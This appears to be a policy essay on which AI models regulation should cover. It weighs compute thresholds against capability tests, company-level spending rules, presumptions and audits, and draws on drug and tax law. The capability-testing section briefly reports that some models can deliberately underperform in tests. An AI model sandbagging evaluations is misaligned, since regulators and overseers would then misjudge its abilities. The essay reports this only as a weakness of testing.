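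In 2024, Heim and Koessler argued for compute thresholds partly on the grounds that they are hard to game. A developer that stays under the threshold by training with less compute usually gets a weaker model, which is roughly what the regulator wanted. This argument assumes that the developer keeps the same model design and training method, and Heim and Koessler expected better methods to weaken it gradually. They also advised regulators to count only pretraining compute. Later stages could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, but they usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, so including them would hardly have changed the total.

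Within months, in September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained with a new method to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, compared o1 with GPT-4o in a 2025 article written jointly with Google DeepMind staff. o1 scored 77% on a test of very difficult science questions, up from GPT-4o's 48%, and 95% on hard mathematics problems, up from 50%. Epoch's best guess is that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o, using less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. Spending the same compute on more pretraining would barely have raised the scores. Some of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer, which doesn't count as training.

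GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, although OpenAI very likely trained it with less compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute* (2025). In Epoch's example, a model costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to refine. With the new reasoning methods, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of refinement could give equal performance. If compute fell in proportion to cost, a model that once needed 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is far below California's threshold and just above the EU's.

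Epoch attributes OpenAI's choice to competition and lack of time, and nothing suggests that the company was avoiding a threshold. The gap was unforeseen, but it undermines the argument that a developer must give up capability to get under a threshold.

Distillation has a similar effect. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger language model's abilities and took 3% as much compute to train. Most rules count only the compute used to train the smaller model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes counting all the compute the developer uses "upstream of the final AI system", partly to close this loophole. That would work, but the rule would also cover many harmless models, because even a weak model distilled from a frontier one would have all of the frontier model's compute added to its total.

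Computing at the time of use is harder to count. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that both the EU threshold and the one in Biden's executive order are silent on it. The paper suggests, as an illustration, that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might match one that needed 10²⁶ if it could reason for longer or try each problem many times. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a combined measure, a weighted sum of two logarithms:

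score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(compute at time of use)

If the weights a and b are equal, a model with a tenth of the training compute gets the same score by using ten times as much compute per answer. The formula describes ability better than training compute alone does, but it is flawed as a legal trigger because compute per answer isn't fixed when training ends. Customers can choose how long a model thinks, and so can anyone with enough chips if the developer publishes the model's weights.

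These findings weaken the claim that compute is hard to game much more than the claim that it is a useful first filter. Epoch and its Google DeepMind co-authors, whose employer has an interest in the answer, still expect new frontier abilities to appear mostly where developers spend the most on compute. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that a rule with no filter would require expensive safety tests on every new model, which large companies could afford but startups could not. Compute is still a good way to find the companies that matter, but it no longer works well for deciding which of their models matter.

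### How many models a fixed number covers

A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They projected that the computing power available for AI would grow about fourfold a year, assumed that 30% to 40% of it would go into training released models, and divided that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) made a similar projection a month later.

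| Date | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025, count | about 30 | 2 | Kumar and Manning |
| Mid-2025, count | 33, and possibly 22 more | not given | Epoch AI |
| Start of 2027, projection | not given | about 30 (10 to 80) | Epoch AI |
| End of 2028, forecast | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) | Kumar and Manning |
| 2030, projection | not given | 235 (61 to 528) | Epoch AI |

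Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90% confidence intervals, while Epoch's are low and high scenarios. The two forecasts are not fully independent, because both extrapolate from Epoch's database of notable models. That database misses many smaller models, so the forecasts are probably too low for a threshold well below the frontier. They could also overestimate how many models a law will cover, since some of the models will never be on sale in the EU or the United States.

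Nobody seems to have published a full count of models above 10²⁵ FLOP for late 2026, and Epoch AI's list stops in mid-2025. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports that developers announced about two such models a month in 2024. At that pace the total would now be close to 70, but the true figure is probably higher because the pace was expected to rise. For 10²⁶ FLOP, the best available guide is a projection of about 30 models by the start of 2027.

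Outside estimates of training compute are partly guesswork because many developers no longer publish the figures. Epoch's most confident estimates may be wrong by a factor of three, and its speculative ones by a factor of 30. Epoch estimates that GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below California's threshold, but other outside estimates are above it. If a company wrongly treated such a model as exempt, an outsider could not prove it from public information.

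### Testing for ability

A capability trigger applies regardless of how a developer built a model, so more efficient training doesn't weaken it. Its weakness is that developers run most of the tests themselves, choose which ones count, and decide how outside testers get access. OpenAI and Anthropic both relied heavily on their own judgement when their models came close to a threshold.

Tests can easily understate what a model can do. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI's o3 does much better with tools, and that Anthropic's Claude Code makes the underlying model far better at programming by connecting it to other software. A tester who leaves out such tools, or allows the model too little time, measures something weaker than what customers will use. A good result therefore shows that a model has an ability, but a bad one may only show that the tester didn't try hard enough. Researchers have also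 found that some models can deliberately underperform in tests.

Test results also arrive late, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that dangerous properties are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. It also argues that if finding a dangerous ability brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look for it. This objection is strong, because the public depends on those same developers for most of what it knows about the risks. But it applies only if the law treats an untested model as safe, and a rule could treat it as unsafe instead.

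### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the law cover large AI developers, regardless of which models they train. Their sample text applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only an example. Ball wrote the paper before joining the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

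The case for basing rules on companies and their spending rests partly on how quickly compute definitions go out of date. If a model keeps learning after release, does all the computing that customers use count as training? If a covered model discovers a better design, and the developer uses it to train a cheaper model below the threshold, should the second model inherit the first one's status? A legislature can answer such questions, but it would have to do so in detail and then revise its answers. The companies at the frontier and the amounts they spend change more slowly than the technology.

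Ball and Ramakrishnan also point to dangers that don't belong to any one model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or hire someone who sabotages its security. It might run hundreds of small models together as a team, each well below any compute threshold. A law that covers the whole company can deal with all of these dangers. It also doesn't need to define a "new" model, because it can require reports at regular intervals and whenever the company makes a decision that may greatly increase risk. They compare AI developers to banks, whose products change constantly and can become dangerous overnight, whereas American law regulates drugs one product at a time, and a pill doesn't change after it leaves the factory.

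This would have prevented several of the disputes over labels. For example, OpenAI's duties would not have depended on whether GPT-4.1 was classified as a frontier model.

One objection is that a company could divide its spending among subsidiaries so that none reached $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with this trick. For example, banking law looks at who controls a group of companies, and labour law can treat closely linked firms as one employer. An attempt would also be conspicuous because so few companies are at the frontier. This is convincing, and California already counts affiliates' revenue. A subtler risk is that a company near the limit could describe some of its work as narrower in its accounts, since the sample text covers research with the "express or foreseeable aim" of broad, human-like ability. The word "foreseeable" helps,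 but it invites the kind of argument that "reasonably anticipated" caused in biosafety.

The other objection, about small developers with dangerous models, is more serious, and Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer to it. They think that if dangerous abilities spread widely, a company-based rule would still be necessary but not sufficient. Such abilities are already spreading fast in at least one field. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the best open-weight model for hacking in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, was only six to seven months behind the best closed models. Anyone can download and modify such a model, and most people who do will never spend $1 billion.

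Spending is a better test than the revenue threshold that California, New York and Illinois chose, because it reflects what a company is building even before the company sells much. All three states also apply their heaviest duties only to companies that have both the revenue and a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, so a company can avoid those duties by staying below either threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a rule that would apply to any company above either a spending threshold or a compute threshold. It would cover a big spender that trains efficiently and a small firm that trains one enormous model, but it would still miss a small firm with a small, dangerous model.

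### Second criteria and designation

Joining criteria with "or" is the simplest safeguard against a proxy that stops working. SB 1047's original wording would have covered a model trained with little compute if it performed as well as a 2024 frontier model. Transformer calls that clause "a bit of a fudge", but says fudges are sometimes necessary in such a fast-moving field. The drawback is that a developer may not know until after training whether its model qualifies. A legislature could reduce this problem by attaching only a duty to notify and test to the vaguer criterion, and reserving the expensive duties for models that the tests show to be dangerous.

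Experience with chips suggests that the choice of criteria matters as much as whether they are joined by "and" or "or". Under the 2023 export rule, a chip could require a licence in several ways, but all of them depended on processing performance, and the H20's strength was its memory. A second criterion adds little if products that escape the first usually escape the second too. For AI models, training compute would be better paired with a measure of performance or of the number of users than with another measure of compute. Advisory work published by JRC for the European Commission examined a model's reach as a criterion, and a way to classify modified models by changes in their behaviour.

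Designation lets a regulator cover cases that nobody foresaw when writing the criteria. There is no public example under the EU AI Act, so the best evidence again comes from chips. The US government in effect designated a single product in April 2025, when it imposed a licence requirement on the H20. The requirement stopped sales at once, but it came late, and the government largely reversed it within months. Designation depends on the regulator's willingness to use it, and each company singled out has a strong reason to lobby against it.

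Publicity can help a rule resist reclassification. Article 52, as reproduced on the unofficial website EU AI Act, requires the Commission to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, so rivals and researchers can notice which models are missing. A drawback of designation is that it relies on discretion, which the Act limits by setting criteria and letting providers ask for reassessment.

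### Presumptions and moving thresholds

A presumption, such as the one in the EU AI Act, puts the burden of doubt on the developer, which knows the most about the model. It could also remove the incentive to avoid testing if the law treated every model from a large developer as dangerous until adequate tests showed otherwise. OpenAI did something close to this voluntarily when it rated GPT-5.3-Codex High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level.

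There is little evidence that presumptions work in AI law, since no provider has publicly contested a classification in the EU. The EcoHealth grant shows how a presumption can fail. The grantee nominally had the burden of proof, but officials accepted its explanation without checking it against published research. A presumption needs somebody with the time and knowledge to reject a bad rebuttal. Developers of harmless models also have to pay to rebut it.

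Relative thresholds address the growing number of covered models. Kumar and Manning studied a rule covering any model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run so far. They expect it to cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, although the number in a given year could be anywhere from six to 35. A regulator could plan its staffing around that estimate. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known run, so the threshold would be about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year, so a year later the threshold might be 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

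A relative threshold is good at identifying frontier models but bad at identifying dangerous ones. A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in the first year would be covered, but one trained with the same compute in the second year would not, even though better methods would have made it more capable. A single model trained with 10²⁸ FLOP, even a mediocre one, would raise the threshold to 10²⁷ and might leave no other model covered. Developers would also have to know the size of their rivals' largest runs, which is often secret, so a regulator would need to collect the figures and announce the threshold in advance. A relative threshold seems best suited to duties that make sense only at the frontier, such as looking for abilities that no model has had before.

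Scheduled updates are a more modest answer to the same problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the EU AI Act lets the Commission change its threshold but contains no formula for doing so. California instead requires its Department of Technology to make yearly recommendations to the legislature. The department must consider whether a developer can work out its status before training begins, how complicated that is, and whether anyone else can verify the answer. It took public comments until June 2026. The register entry for the first report, State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, shows no filing yet, though the report isn't due until 1 January 2027.

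Those criteria are sensible, and most rules have neglected one of them, outside verification. But the department can only recommend changes, and the legislature may do nothing. A timetable also gives lobbyists a fixed date to target every year. An update that took effect automatically unless the legislature rejected it would be stronger, but it would give officials more power.

### What drug and tax law have learned

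None of these safeguards directly targets a company that changes its product only to escape a rule. Drug and tax law have rules that do, and officials have decades of experience applying them.

In the early 1980s, chemists in the United States sold "designer drugs" that differed slightly from banned ones and were therefore legal until the government listed them. Congress responded with the Federal Analogue Act of 1986. The act treats a substance meant for human consumption as banned if its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug in the two strictest legal categories and it has a similar effect, or the seller claims or intends that it does. The wording left some doubt about whether both structure and effect had to be similar, but most courts decided that they did.

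The act has put sellers in prison, but it is hard to apply. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal court in Colorado found it too vague to use against the sellers of one drug, because experts couldn't agree on how to judge whether two chemical structures were similar. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the substance was controlled or knew the features that made it an analogue. That protects people who make honest mistakes, but it gives prosecutors more to prove in each case. Similarity may also come up again in the next trial, with new experts.

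Officials eventually went back to a rule for the most dangerous family. In 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration temporarily banned all fentanyl-related substances, which it defined by specific changes to fentanyl's structure, and Congress made the ban permanent in 2025. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2021 that police and customs encounters with these substances fell by nearly 90% between 2016–2017 and 2018–2019. The ban was probably not the only reason, because China, a major source, imposed its own in 2019. Fentanyl itself was already illegal and remained plentiful, so the drop didn't end the overdose crisis. Scientists also objected that the ban covered untested compounds, some of which might be harmless or medically useful.

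This sequence fits Kaplow's argument that a detailed rule is worth writing once the same conduct keeps recurring. The vague clause was useful for dealing with new drugs until officials knew enough to describe a whole class of them, but it was a poor substitute for updating the list.

Tax law tests purpose more directly. Since 2010, where US courts apply the economic substance doctrine, a statute has required that a transaction meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from federal income tax, and that the taxpayer have a substantial purpose other than saving that tax. The penalty for failing is 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if the taxpayer did not adequately disclose the facts. Britain's general anti-abuse rule, which dates from 2013, applies to arrangements that no one could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action. The tax authority must seek an independent panel's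 opinion before using the rule. The panel published its first opinion in 2017 and sided with the authority.

A comparable clause for AI might test whether a change to a model or product reduced the risk or merely moved it out of a category, and whether the developer had a substantial reason for the change apart from the rule. Nvidia's H800 would probably fail both parts. The H20 would be a harder case, because Nvidia gave up most of the processing performance the government chose to limit. GPT-5 would pass easily, since OpenAI had ordinary commercial reasons to train it efficiently. That result is fair to OpenAI, but an efficiently trained model may be just as dangerous whatever its developer's motives, so only a second criterion or a designation would bring it under the rule.

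The drawback is uncertainty, which is harder to justify when the penalty is prison than when it is money. An AI rule could follow tax law by using civil penalties and doubling them for undisclosed facts. A developer with a doubtful case would then have good reason to describe it to the regulator. Several of the disputes in biosafety and AI got worse because a party left out awkward facts or waited until afterwards to explain how it had read the rules.

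### Who classifies and who checks

Outside classification addresses the conflict of interest that arises when a developer or funder decides its own status. It works poorly if outsiders see only what the interested party sends them, as they did under the P3CO framework. METR's study of Anthropic worked better. METR saw internal data, and soon after the study came out, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold, though the timing doesn't prove that the study prompted it. But METR depended on Anthropic's permission, which a regulator with legal powers would not need.

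Outside classifiers cost money, take time, and need enough technical skill to disagree with the developer. Britain's panel suggests a cheaper arrangement, in which the regulated party does its own classification and independent experts consider only the contested cases. This works as long as someone notices the cases that should be contested.

Regulators can catch reclassification by auditing claims that a rule does not apply. The July 2026 pathogen policy allows random audits of such claims, but AI laws include few such checks. Illinois requires annual audits only of companies that already count as large frontier developers, so the audits can't find a company that wrongly says it isn't one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that neither the EU AI Act nor Biden's executive order established an independent technical way to check that reported compute is accurate or that developers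 have disclosed every relevant training run.

Tax research offers good evidence on what makes checking effective. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven et al., 2011) describes an experiment in which the Danish authorities thoroughly audited a random half of more than 40,000 taxpayers. Evasion was close to zero for income that an employer or bank had also reported, but substantial for income that only the taxpayer reported. Audits and letters threatening audits both led people to declare more of this self-reported income. AI compute is now mostly like self-reported income, because only the developer reports it.

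Companies that rent out chips could report their customers' use to regulators, much as employers and banks report income to tax authorities. Executive Order 14110 included a version of this idea by requiring reports on clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second and had fast enough links. At full speed, a cluster of exactly that size would take just under 12 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, so officials could have used the reports to identify where a frontier model might be in training. The records would not show which jobs a customer ran, and they would miss developers that own their chips unless owners had to report too. A developer could also spread its training over several providers, so a regulator would have to combine their reports. But a developer that claimed to have stayed below a threshold would know that someone else held figures that could contradict the claim.
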